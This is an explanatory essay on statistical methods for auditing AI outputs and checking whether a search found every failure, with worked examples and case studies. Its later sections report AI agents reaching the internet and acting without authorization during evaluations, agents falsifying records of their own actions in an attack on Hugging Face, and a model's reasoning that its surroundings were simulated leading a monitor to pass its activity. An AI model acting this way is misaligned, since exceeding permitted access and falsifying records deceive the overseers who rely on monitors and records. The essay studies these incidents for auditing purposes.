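Suppose a stricter cutoff makes the judge flag 60 of the failures and 0.05% of the sound outputs, or about five. The estimated share of wrong entries is then 5 out of 65, just under 8%, so the list meets a 10% target. If only ten outputs in the set failed, the same cutoff might flag six failures and five sound outputs. The estimate would then be about 45%, so the procedure would reject that cutoff.

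Bates and colleagues proved that with conformal p-values the false discovery rate is at most the target rate α times the share of sound outputs. For a 10% target, the bound is 9.9% if 1% of outputs fail and 5% if half do. The procedure is therefore more cautious than necessary when failures are common.

A correction by John Storey uses this slack by estimating the share of sound outputs. The p-values of sound outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half are above 0.5, while failures seldom have p-values that high. The estimate is one plus the number of p-values above 0.5, divided by half the number of outputs. In the example it is (1 + 2)/5, or 60%. The auditor can then run the procedure with an α of 10%/0.6, or about 16.7%. This selects the same five outputs, but the limit for a sixth rises from 0.06 to 0.10. Bates and colleagues proved that the correction also works with conformal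 p-values. When failures are rare, the correction makes hardly any difference. If 1% of outputs fail, an auditor who knew this exactly could raise α only from 10% to 10.1%.

### What the result assumes

The reference outputs must be sound, and nobody may have used them to build or adjust the judge. They must also be *exchangeable* with the sound outputs in the audited set, meaning that someone who saw them all shuffled together could not tell which came from where. The proof by Bates and colleagues also requires the sound outputs to be independent of one another. The p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same references, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that this dependence does no harm. An unusually low-scoring reference set lowers every p-value together, and the procedure still works when p-values tend to rise and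 fall together.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. Li found that judges' false alarm rates differ from one agent to another, so sound outputs from last year's agent may be poor references for this year's. The safest way to get references is to draw a random sample from the audited set, label it by hand and keep the sound outputs. But the labeled sample also gives the auditor an estimate of the failure rate, though the procedure doesn't use it.

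### The total comes back as a cost

With n references, a conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), the value for an output that scores higher than every reference. The procedure can list k of m outputs only if this minimum is at most αk/m. With 10,000 outputs and an α of 10%, the number of references needed depends heavily on the number of failures.

| Failures that outscore every reference | p-value needed | References needed |
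|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 99,999 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 999 |

At ten minutes per output, checking 99,999 references would take nearly 16,700 hours, ten times as long as reading the whole audited set. Checking 999 would take about 167 hours. An auditor who has no idea how many outputs fail therefore doesn't know how many references to collect.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, reach the same rule of about m/(αk) references, where k is the number of failures that stand out enough to detect. They also show that if the reference set is much smaller than the audited set, no procedure that relies only on these scores can, in general, both limit the false discovery rate and find nearly as many failures as would be possible if the auditor knew the exact distribution of scores for sound outputs.

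*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 references, 1,000 audited outputs and a 10% target. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the list must have at least ten entries or none. If the judge scores every failure above every sound output, the procedure finds all the failures when there are ten, but only 3.1% of them on average when there are five. With five, it can list them only when enough sound outputs also happen to get very low p-values.

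An empty list always meets the target for the false discovery rate because it has no wrong entries. It may mean that nothing failed, that the judge is poor, or that there were too few references. Before starting, an auditor can at least calculate how many failures it would take to produce a non-empty list.

Even with a large reference set, a failure gets a p-value low enough for the list only if the judge scores it above nearly all sound outputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that two scoring methods with the same overall ability to rank failures above sound outputs could therefore differ by tens of percentage points in the share of failures they found.

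### A guarantee about the average list

The false discovery rate is an average over all the reference sets and audited sets that the auditor might have drawn, so the share of false discoveries in a particular list can be much higher.

In one case, 100 failures all outscore 999 references. Each of the 9,900 sound outputs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing the same, so on average about ten of them end up on the list. That number can vary widely because all the outputs are compared with the same top reference score, and if that score is low, many sound outputs will beat it. The chance that none gets onto the list is about 9%, and so is the chance that 25 or more do, which would make at least a fifth of the list wrong. The share of wrong entries averages about 8%, so the procedure meets its 10% target.

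*On the Benjamini–Hochberg method* notes that if the procedure selects a substantial share of a large set, such as a tenth, the actual share of wrong entries is practically equal to the false discovery rate. In an audit where 1% of outputs fail, the list is likely to contain far fewer than a tenth of the outputs.

Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%, instead of only on average. With n references, the smallest possible p-value becomes about 4.6/n, so reaching 0.001 takes about 4,600 references instead of 999.

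*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) instead calculates an upper limit on the share of wrong entries in the actual list. The limit holds at every possible cutoff at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The calculation uses simulated p-values for sound outputs. These can be simulated because their joint distribution depends only on the number of references and audited outputs, not on the judge or the data. In tests on predicting which drugs bind to which proteins, the limits stayed above the true share of wrong entries and were tighter than those from an earlier method.

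An auditor with these limits can choose the cutoff after seeing the results, which the standard procedure doesn't allow. Under that procedure, someone who sets α at 5%, finds the list too short and tries again at 10% no longer has a valid guarantee. Similarly, if an auditor publishes only the entries from a finished list that concern one company, the false discovery rate among those may be higher than the target.

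### The chance that a given entry is wrong

Whether an output gets onto the list depends partly on the other outputs. The fifth output in the worked example has a p-value of 0.03. If the other nine p-values had all been above 0.2, the fifth output would have needed a p-value of 0.01 or less, so the list would have been empty even though the evidence about that output was the same.

Entries near the cutoff are also less reliable than the average entry. *The edge of discovery* (Soloff, Xiang and Fithian, 2022) repeated the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper with a target false discovery rate of 5%. In some settings, the last entry on the list was wrong more than 30% of the time.

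The *local false discovery rate*, which the statistician Bradley Efron and colleagues introduced in 2001, is the probability that an output with a particular score is sound. It is

(share of outputs that are sound × how common the score is among sound outputs) / how common the score is among all outputs.

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, applies this to a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Efron estimated that 93% of the genes had no connection with the disease. One narrow band of high scores contained 17 genes, where 2.68 unconnected genes would be expected by chance. The local false discovery rate in that band is therefore 2.68/17, or about 16%.

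The formula needs the failure rate, whose equivalent here is the 7% of genes connected with the disease. But if Efron had assumed that no genes were connected, the figure would have risen only to 17%. An auditor who likewise assumes a failure rate of zero gets an upper limit on the chance that an entry is wrong. The limit is close to the true figure when failures are rare, and twice the true figure when half of the outputs fail. As with the false discovery rate, the auditor still has to count how many outputs in the set have scores similar to the entry's, and that count already reflects how common failures are.

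The prostate study also shows how much smaller a list can be than the total. If 7% of the genes are connected with the disease, the total is about 422, but only 51 genes had a local false discovery rate of 20% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% target listed 60. Efron expected a repeat of the study to give a different list of about 50 genes, barely overlapping with the first.

Other evidence about a particular output changes this probability, just as it changes the precision of a flag. In Efron's example, a gene's local false discovery rate falls from 40% to about 7% if researchers had already given that gene a 50% chance of being connected with the disease, instead of the 10% chance for genes in general. Efron agrees in his *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on the paper with a suggestion to use both measures, the ordinary rate to choose the list and the local rate to show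 how certain each entry is.

Soloff and colleagues propose a procedure that limits the chance that the last entry on the list is wrong, without needing the failure rate. It subtracts αk/m from the kth smallest p-value and ends the list where the result is lowest. In the worked example, the first five results are −0.009, −0.016, −0.018, −0.021 and −0.020, so the list has four entries instead of five. The fifth p-value is 0.011 larger than the fourth, which is more than the 0.01 allowed for each added entry. The last entry then has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, again averaged over many audits. The proof assumes that the p-values are independent, and conformal p-values are not.

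### Some of these outputs fail, but which?

An auditor can also certify that a list contains at least a certain number of failures without certifying any particular entry. Suppose two outputs, A and B, have independent p-values of 0.06, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of error. Neither output can be certified as a failure on its own. But if both were sound, the product of their p-values would be 0.0036 or less only about 2.4% of the time. Because this is below 5%, the auditor can conclude that at least one of them fails.

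*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) turns this into a general method. The auditor tests the hypothesis "all of these are sound" for every possible group of outputs, and concludes that a group contains a failure only if the test rejects the hypothesis for that group and for every larger group that includes it. Here, the auditor can certify that A fails and that at least one of B and C fails, so at least two of the three fail. The probability that all of these statements are true is at least 95%, so the auditor can choose any list after seeing the results.

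When applied to the whole set, the method gives a lower bound on the total number of failures. It can reject the claim that outputs are sound but can't establish that claim, so it never gives a useful upper bound and can't show that a list of failures is complete.

The bounds become weak in large sets. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) reports that the method's power is good with a few dozen hypotheses but deteriorates as the number grows into the hundreds. Combining p-values that share a reference set can also cause too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues show that if the audited set is three times as large as the reference set, the usual test based on the product of p-values has a 20.5% chance of a false alarm instead of the intended 5%. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) adapts Goeman and Solari's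 approach to conformal p-values and gives a lower bound for any subset the auditor picks.

### Using labelled failures as well

A randomly chosen labelled sample usually contains both failures and sound outputs. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed *conformal selection* for this situation. In the version they recommend for yes-or-no outcomes, each unlabelled output gets a p-value that is a fraction. The numerator is one plus the number of sound labelled outputs that score at least as high as the unlabelled one, and the denominator is one plus the number of all labelled outputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then uses these p-values to select which outputs to list.

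One test of conformal selection used thousands of molecules, of which only 3% were active against HIV. An ordinary method whose predictions were right for 90% of molecules overall was wrong about roughly 80% of the molecules it selected as active. Even when its predictions were right for 99% of molecules overall, more than 35% of the molecules it selected were inactive. Over 100 random splits of the data, conformal selection kept the false discovery rate close to each target, from 11% to 30%, and found many more active molecules than the Bonferroni correction.

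Dividing by the size of the whole labelled sample makes the guarantee depend on the failure rate again. If half of the labelled outputs fail, each p-value is about half as large as it would be with only sound outputs as references. A list with a 10% target still meets it if half of the audited outputs fail too, but its false discovery rate could be nearly 20% if only 1% of them fail. With only sound outputs as references, the guarantee holds at any failure rate in the audited set, provided the sound outputs in the two sets are alike.

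*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied conformal selection to language models to certify good answers rather than failures. OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat answered questions from the TriviaQA and CoQA datasets, and an answer counted as good if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. Gui and colleagues trained a program to predict which answers were good, calculated p-values from labelled answers it had not seen, and selected from 500 new answers. A wrong entry on such a list is a bad answer that somebody will go on to use. If only 1% of answers are bad, a list of every answer already meets a 10% error target, so certifying good answers is most helpful for models that fail often. An auditor looking for failures would swap the good and bad labels.

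Several 2025 studies extend the approach. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) handles answers that arrive one at a time, and tests this with LLaMA-2-13B-chat on the same two datasets, with targets from 0 to 80%. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar method to decide which AI-written labels to accept without a human check. The share of wrong labels stayed below the target for image classification, question answering and open-ended text. On open-ended text, the method also accepted many more correct labels than a rival one. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) allows for criteria with several parts, such as outputs that are both false and harmful. The guarantee doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers, so replacing LLaMA-2 with a newer model would mainly affect how many answers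 make the list.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) computes conformal p-values using prompts that led to no hallucination as references, and combines several scores for each new prompt. It limits the false alarm rate but not the false discovery rate, so its precision still depends on how common hallucinations are.

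## Can an audit show that it found every failure?

The procedures for certifying a list of failures limit how many of its entries are wrong, but not how many failures are missing from it. An auditor who calls a list complete is making a claim about a count, namely that the number of missing failures is zero.

An audit can sometimes show that it found every failure by checking every output. If the failure is code that crashes on a given input, a program can run all 10,000 outputs on that input and list every one that crashes. Most failures take longer to check, so the auditor reads only the outputs that a judge has flagged. Whether the list of failures is complete then depends on the outputs that nobody has read.

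### Sampling the unflagged outputs

In the running example, the judge flags 585 of the 10,000 outputs. Suppose reviewers recheck all 585 without error and confirm 90 failures. They then read a random sample of 500 of the 9,415 unflagged outputs and find no failures. The judge missed ten failures, but a random sample of 500 has a 58% chance of including none of them, so finding none doesn't show that the judge caught every failure.

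To work out how many missed failures a clean sample leaves room for, let p be the share of unflagged outputs that fail. Each output drawn is sound with probability 1 − p, so all 500 are sound with probability (1 − p)<sup>500</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>500</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/500</sup> ≈ 0.00597.

Multiplying by 9,415 gives about 56 missed failures. If there were more, the sample would have had less than a 5% chance of coming out clean. The reviewers can therefore say only that the judge's recall is at least

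90 / (90 + 56) ≈ 62%.

Its true recall is 90%.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the upper bound on p at about 3/n for n clean outputs. Taking logarithms of the equation for the sample gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. For 500 clean outputs, the bound is 0.6%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the bound on missed failures rises to about 86.

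The formula treats the draws as independent, but an auditor would not read the same output twice. Accounting for this lowers the bound from 56 to 54, and the effect is greater when the sample is a large share of the set. The table gives the exact bounds at 95% confidence and the reading times at ten minutes per output.

| Unflagged outputs read, all sound | Most failures that could remain | Recall at least | Reading time |
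|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 54 | 62% | 83 hours |
| 2,000 | 12 | 88% | 333 hours |
| 4,708 (half) | 4 | 96% | 785 hours |
| 8,945 | 0 | 100% | 1,491 hours |

To rule out even one missed failure with 95% confidence, reviewers have to read 95% of the unflagged outputs, because a smaller sample would have less than a 95% chance of including that failure. Sampling therefore saves them only 5% of the reading.

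In this example, the larger samples would probably include a missed failure anyway. A sample of 2,000 has a 91% chance of including at least one of the ten. Finding one adds to the list but weakens the evidence that the list is complete. If one of the first 500 outputs fails, the upper bound on the judge's misses rises from 56 to about 89, and the recall that the reviewers can certify falls to about 50%.

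All these figures assume that the reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 80%, a clean sample of 500 is consistent with as many as 70 missed failures. Reading more outputs won't help them find a kind of failure that they can't recognise at all.

### Elusion tests

Lawyers use the same check. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions. Lawyers often let software pick out the documents that look relevant, then read a random sample of the rest. They call the share of discarded documents that are relevant *elusion*, and the check an *elusion test*. US courts generally expect a reasonable search, not a perfect one, so an elusion test can be enough for them.

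Lawyers' own sense of how thoroughly they have searched is unreliable. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron followed a legal team searching about 40,000 documents. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and estimated that the lawyers had found about 20%.

Elusion can also mislead when failures are rare. In the running example, it is 10 out of 9,415, or about 0.1%. A judge that flagged nothing would have zero recall, leaving all 100 failures among 10,000 unflagged outputs. Its elusion would still be only 1%, so its developer could truthfully report that 99% of the outputs it passed were sound. To assess completeness, an auditor has to convert the percentage into a number of failures and compare that with the number already found.

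### Comparing two searches

Another approach is to search twice and see how much the results overlap. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that two reviewers each go through a set of outputs. The first finds 60 failures, the second finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 60, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the failures, the total is

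60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

Between them the reviewers found 70 different failures, so the estimate is that both missed five.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 40 | 20 |
| First reviewer missed it | 10 | 5 (estimated) |

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to find a failure the first missed as one the first found. That is why the second row has the same two-to-one ratio as the first. If the assumption holds, chance variation gives the estimate a standard error of about 3, so the total could easily be 80.

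The assumption itself can cause a much larger error. Suppose there are 100 failures, and 25 are too subtle for either reviewer to find. Of the other 75, the first reviewer finds 80% and the second finds two-thirds, independently. They will typically find 60 and 50, with 40 in common, as before. The estimate is still 75, but the reviewers have missed 30 failures instead of five, and they couldn't tell this from their results.

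A third reviewer helps somewhat, because the auditor can check whether the first two tended to find the same failures among those the third found. But the auditor still has to assume that the pattern holds for failures that all three missed.

Independence can also fail in the other direction. If one reviewer concentrates on fake citations and the other on medical advice, they will find few of the same failures, and the estimate will be too high. With AI judges, the overlap is more likely to be too large, because even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli found. If two models produce nearly identical lists, an auditor can't tell from the overlap alone whether both searches were thorough or both missed the same failures.

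### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

An auditor may also want to know whether the audit has missed whole kinds of failure. While breaking codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing worked out how to estimate the chance that the next item will be of a new kind, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of items seen.

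Suppose an auditor sorts a random sample of 90 failures into kinds, and six of the kinds have only one example each. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 6/90, or about 7%. This is the share of the 90 failures that would have been of a new kind if the auditor had already seen only the other 89.

The 7% is an estimate of how common the unseen kinds are combined. There might be one such kind or 50. The figure also depends on how finely the auditor sorts failures, since dividing "fake citation" into fake cases, fake statutes and fake articles will probably produce more kinds with only one example.

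The judge picked out the 90 confirmed failures in the running example, so they are not a random sample of failures. If the judge never flags a kind of failure, that kind can't appear among the 90. A Good–Turing estimate based on them would apply only to the kinds of failure the judge flags.

In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed using this kind of estimate in software testing. In *fuzzing*, a program feeds many random inputs to the software under test and records which path through the code each one takes. If, after a million inputs, 20 paths have been taken exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 in a million. An input that triggers a new bug will usually take a new path, so this is a rough ceiling on the chance that the next input reveals a new bug.

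Many fuzzers don't choose their inputs independently, though. They keep the inputs that triggered new behavior and build on them, which makes later discoveries more likely. In 2021 Böhme and colleagues found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers, so an engineer who relied on them would stop testing much too early. The same problem arises when people testing an AI model build on prompts that have already worked.

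### Anthropic's search for further incidents

Congressman Casar asked Anthropic whether its three disclosed incidents were the only ones. Until July 2026, the company's checks could not have settled this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for measuring common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If Anthropic had reviewed one run in 100, for example, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs behind the three incidents.

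Anthropic began a full search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and identified all three incidents by the next day.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on AI agents to search for incidents because there were a great many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and scanning them revealed the fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

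An elusion test on the 141,006 runs would not have exposed this mistake, because a sample can only contain failures from the set it is drawn from. The July report dated the earliest incidents to April, but the missing fourth incident happened about three months earlier. The report also noted that the newest of the three models had behaved best, while warning against drawing conclusions from so few cases. The fourth incident involved an older model, yet Anthropic finds it less concerning than the others, largely because the model repeatedly tried to abort its task.

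Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of helper agents. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

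An incident was found only if both stages caught it. If each stage caught 90% of the incidents that reached it, the search would find 81%. The first stage passed over about 472 million transcripts, so sampling them would reveal little about what it had missed. Even if a random sample of 100,000 contained no incidents, up to about 14,000 of the 472 million transcripts could still contain them, by the rule of three.

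The known incidents provide a different test. If the search finds each incident with probability r, independently, it finds all four with probability r<sup>4</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

r = 0.05<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 0.47.

Finding four out of four therefore shows only that recall is at least 47%, at 95% confidence. At that recall, a search that found four incidents would typically have missed another four or five. Counting the seven runs instead of the four incidents would raise the bound to 65%, but four of those runs repeated one test with the same target, so they are hardly independent.

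Even 47% is too high unless the four incidents were a random sample of all incidents, and there are several reasons to doubt that. Anthropic had already found all four by searching transcripts, so a search of this kind could find them. It also knew about them when it designed the wider scan, and could have noticed if its methods missed them. All four came from cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, in which the model was told in the prompt that there was no internet access. An incident in a training environment or in a helper agent's log might look different. Treating the earlier searches and the wider one as a capture–recapture study gives an estimated total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 incidents, with none missed, but the searches are too closely related for that estimate to be reliable.

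A model that reviews transcripts can overlook a serious incident. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors, which uses a Claude model to review transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents from July. It would probably have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because in another of the incidents the monitor flagged activity only because the model involved had remarked on the harm it had done.

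This monitor may not have been the one used in the wider scan, which did find the Mythos 5 incident. But Claude also did the second-stage review in that scan, and a transcript that nobody knew about could have persuaded it in the same way.

A monitor can have high recall and still be of little use for finding incidents. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three July incidents, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would also have triggered on harmless runs of such exercises, and Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much.

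The September result also applies only to the transcripts Anthropic searched and the severity it was looking for. It doesn't cover an incident the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The less severe cases Anthropic reported in October don't contradict the result. The company described them as the cases "identified to date", so there may be more.

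A more convincing test would be to plant artificial incidents among the transcripts without telling the search's designers what those incidents look like. Finding all of 59 planted incidents would support a recall of at least 95%. The result would apply to real incidents only if the planted ones were as varied and as hard to spot, and nobody can be sure of that for unforeseen kinds of incident.

### Tracing messages back to transcripts

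Wijk and colleagues had a better way to test completeness when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity was in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. They also had a copy of the agents' message board, so they could draw messages from it at random and search the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.

They first did this with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. That is 20%, but with so few messages the true share could have been from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then repeated the check with a larger sample, including about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and concluded that the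 set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

The investigators warned in their draft that they could be missing important events. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected these with a simple search for any use of the message board. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts, from which they learned that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They substantially revised their report.

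They also drew 100 new messages to test the larger set. An AI agent searched the transcripts and traced 93 of the messages to the exact actions that produced them. For six more, it identified which agent was responsible but not the action, mostly because the transcript was cut off or missing a stretch of activity. It could not trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it.

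These are reasonable estimates, but 100 messages can't guarantee them. With 99 out of 100 traced to an agent, the 95% lower confidence bound is about 95%. With 93 out of 100 traced to an action, it is about 87%. Tracing mistakes could push the figures either way. The AI agent may have overlooked messages, as OpenAI's second search of the smaller set showed, or matched a message to the wrong agent.

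The test also measures the share of messages, not the share of agents. An agent that posted 1,000 messages was 1,000 times as likely to come up as an agent that posted one, and an agent that only read the board could not come up. The test also could not detect activity that left no messages on this board. The investigators searched the transcripts for other channels and found several, which they think carried a small minority of the communication.

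The copy of the board came from about 20 million stored entries, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. The investigators worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication. This would be hard to establish by sampling alone, because even if a random sample of 1,000 entries contained no messages, there could still be about 56,000 among the rest, nearly as many as the 63,000 non-file messages the investigators had identified on the board.

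### "At least 96"

To count the agents that had falsified records, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through every transcript, and found clear evidence in 96. An earlier search for deception in general had missed this behaviour entirely. They also knew of several cases that the new search had missed, including one involving the agent that had started the message board. They therefore wrote "at least 96" and said that they expected the true number to be somewhat higher.

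Known misses can sometimes turn a lower bound into an estimate. If the investigators had found 20 cases by an independent method, and the search had caught 15 of them, its recall would be about 75% and the total about 128. This is capture–recapture again, and it would work only if the search were as likely to catch those 20 cases as the rest. Here, the hardest cases might not be visible to anyone. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the investigators point out that more sophisticated ones would have been designed to be harder to detect.

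The investigators also doubted the AI models that did most of the searching, calling them "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled the investigation. They checked what they could, but the models had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could not have covered the same material in the six days available.

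An unreliable searcher weakens claims about what it didn't find more than claims about what it found. One of the report's headings reads that agents "did not attempt to notify humans" about the misconduct they saw. The search behind it returned ten possible cases of agents trying to alert people or considering it. Some were false alarms, and in the three to six real ones the agent considered alerting someone but didn't. A person can check each of those cases by opening the transcript. But the claim that no agent tried depends on how well the model read all the other transcripts, and the search for falsified records had shown that it could miss things.

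## Can the number of failures be known without knowing which outputs fail?

An auditor can often estimate how many outputs fail without knowing which ones. In the running example, about 85% of the judge's flags are wrong. The auditor can still work out the true failure rate from the number of flags if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

### Subtracting the false alarms

The flagged outputs are the failures that the judge caught plus the sound outputs that it flagged by mistake. As shares of the whole set,

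flagged share = recall × failure rate + false alarm rate × (1 − failure rate).

The right-hand side equals the false alarm rate plus (recall − false alarm rate) × failure rate. Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate).

For the running example, this is

(0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01,

which is the true rate of 1%. Each of the 585 flags is as doubtful as before.

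Statisticians call this the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, and machine-learning researchers call it the adjusted count method. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the method to correct its judge's results.

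The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. This table shows what an auditor would conclude from the same 585 flags under different assumptions about the judge.

| Assumed false alarm rate | Assumed recall | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 90% | 2.2% |
| 6% | 90% | −0.2% |
| 5% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 45% | 2.1% |

Getting the false alarm rate wrong by one percentage point distorts the estimated number of failures about as much as getting recall wrong by half. Shen and colleagues show that, for small errors, the importance of the false alarm rate relative to recall equals the ratio of sound outputs to failures, which is 99 to 1 here.

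A negative rate means that the assumptions don't fit the data. A judge that wrongly flags 6% of sound outputs and catches 90% of failures should flag at least 6% of any large set, so a flagged share of 5.85% must be due to chance or to a wrong assumption. Some researchers replace negative results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever its judge flags less than 3.2% of items, the judge's estimated false alarm rate. But that estimate comes from three mistakes on 94 items, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 8%. A corrected rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that there are no failures.

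*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the correction to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, which an earlier study had estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and −1.0% if two had.

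The correction also can't make up for a judge that misses nearly every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in conversations with AI agents. With recall that low, if the judge flags 10% of outputs, between 29% and 56% could be defective. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, so there was no flagged share to correct.

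Even an auditor who knows both error rates exactly has to allow for chance. If each sound output has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of false alarms among 9,900 sound outputs will usually fall within about 43 of the expected 495. After the correction, an estimate of 100 failures has a margin of about 50 either way.

### When the judge's error rates are uncertain

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and they used 10% of the human votes to measure its errors. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points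 wide and contained the true figure 95% to 99% of the time.

The intervals can become too wide to be useful when there are fewer human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, with 40 to 50 human labels for each pair. The judges were poor, and the correction's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. The best alternatives' intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

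Most of these alternatives build on *prediction-powered inference*, which doesn't need the judge's recall or false alarm rate. Suppose the auditor in the running example reads a random 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs. The judge flagged 5.85% of this sample, but 1% fail, so the flagged share overstates the failure rate by 4.85 points. Subtracting 4.85 points from the flagged share of the whole set gives an estimated failure rate of 1%.

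In this case the auditor would do better to ignore the judge than to use prediction-powered inference. Ten failures in 1,000 outputs give an estimate of 1% with a margin of about 0.6 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference would give a margin more than twice as wide, because the judge's many false alarms add noise. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving a noisy judge less weight. Here it would give the judge's figures about 15% of their full weight, which would help about as much as reading another 130 outputs.

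Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than using the same human labels directly. If 1% of outputs fail and the judge catches 90% of those failures, its false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.7% to meet this condition. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met it, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

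The correction is useful mainly because an auditor may be able to reuse error rates measured earlier. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1% to 10% and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge now flags 13.5% of outputs, and the correction correctly gives 10%. Subtracting the old overstatement of 4.85 percentage points would instead give 8.65%.

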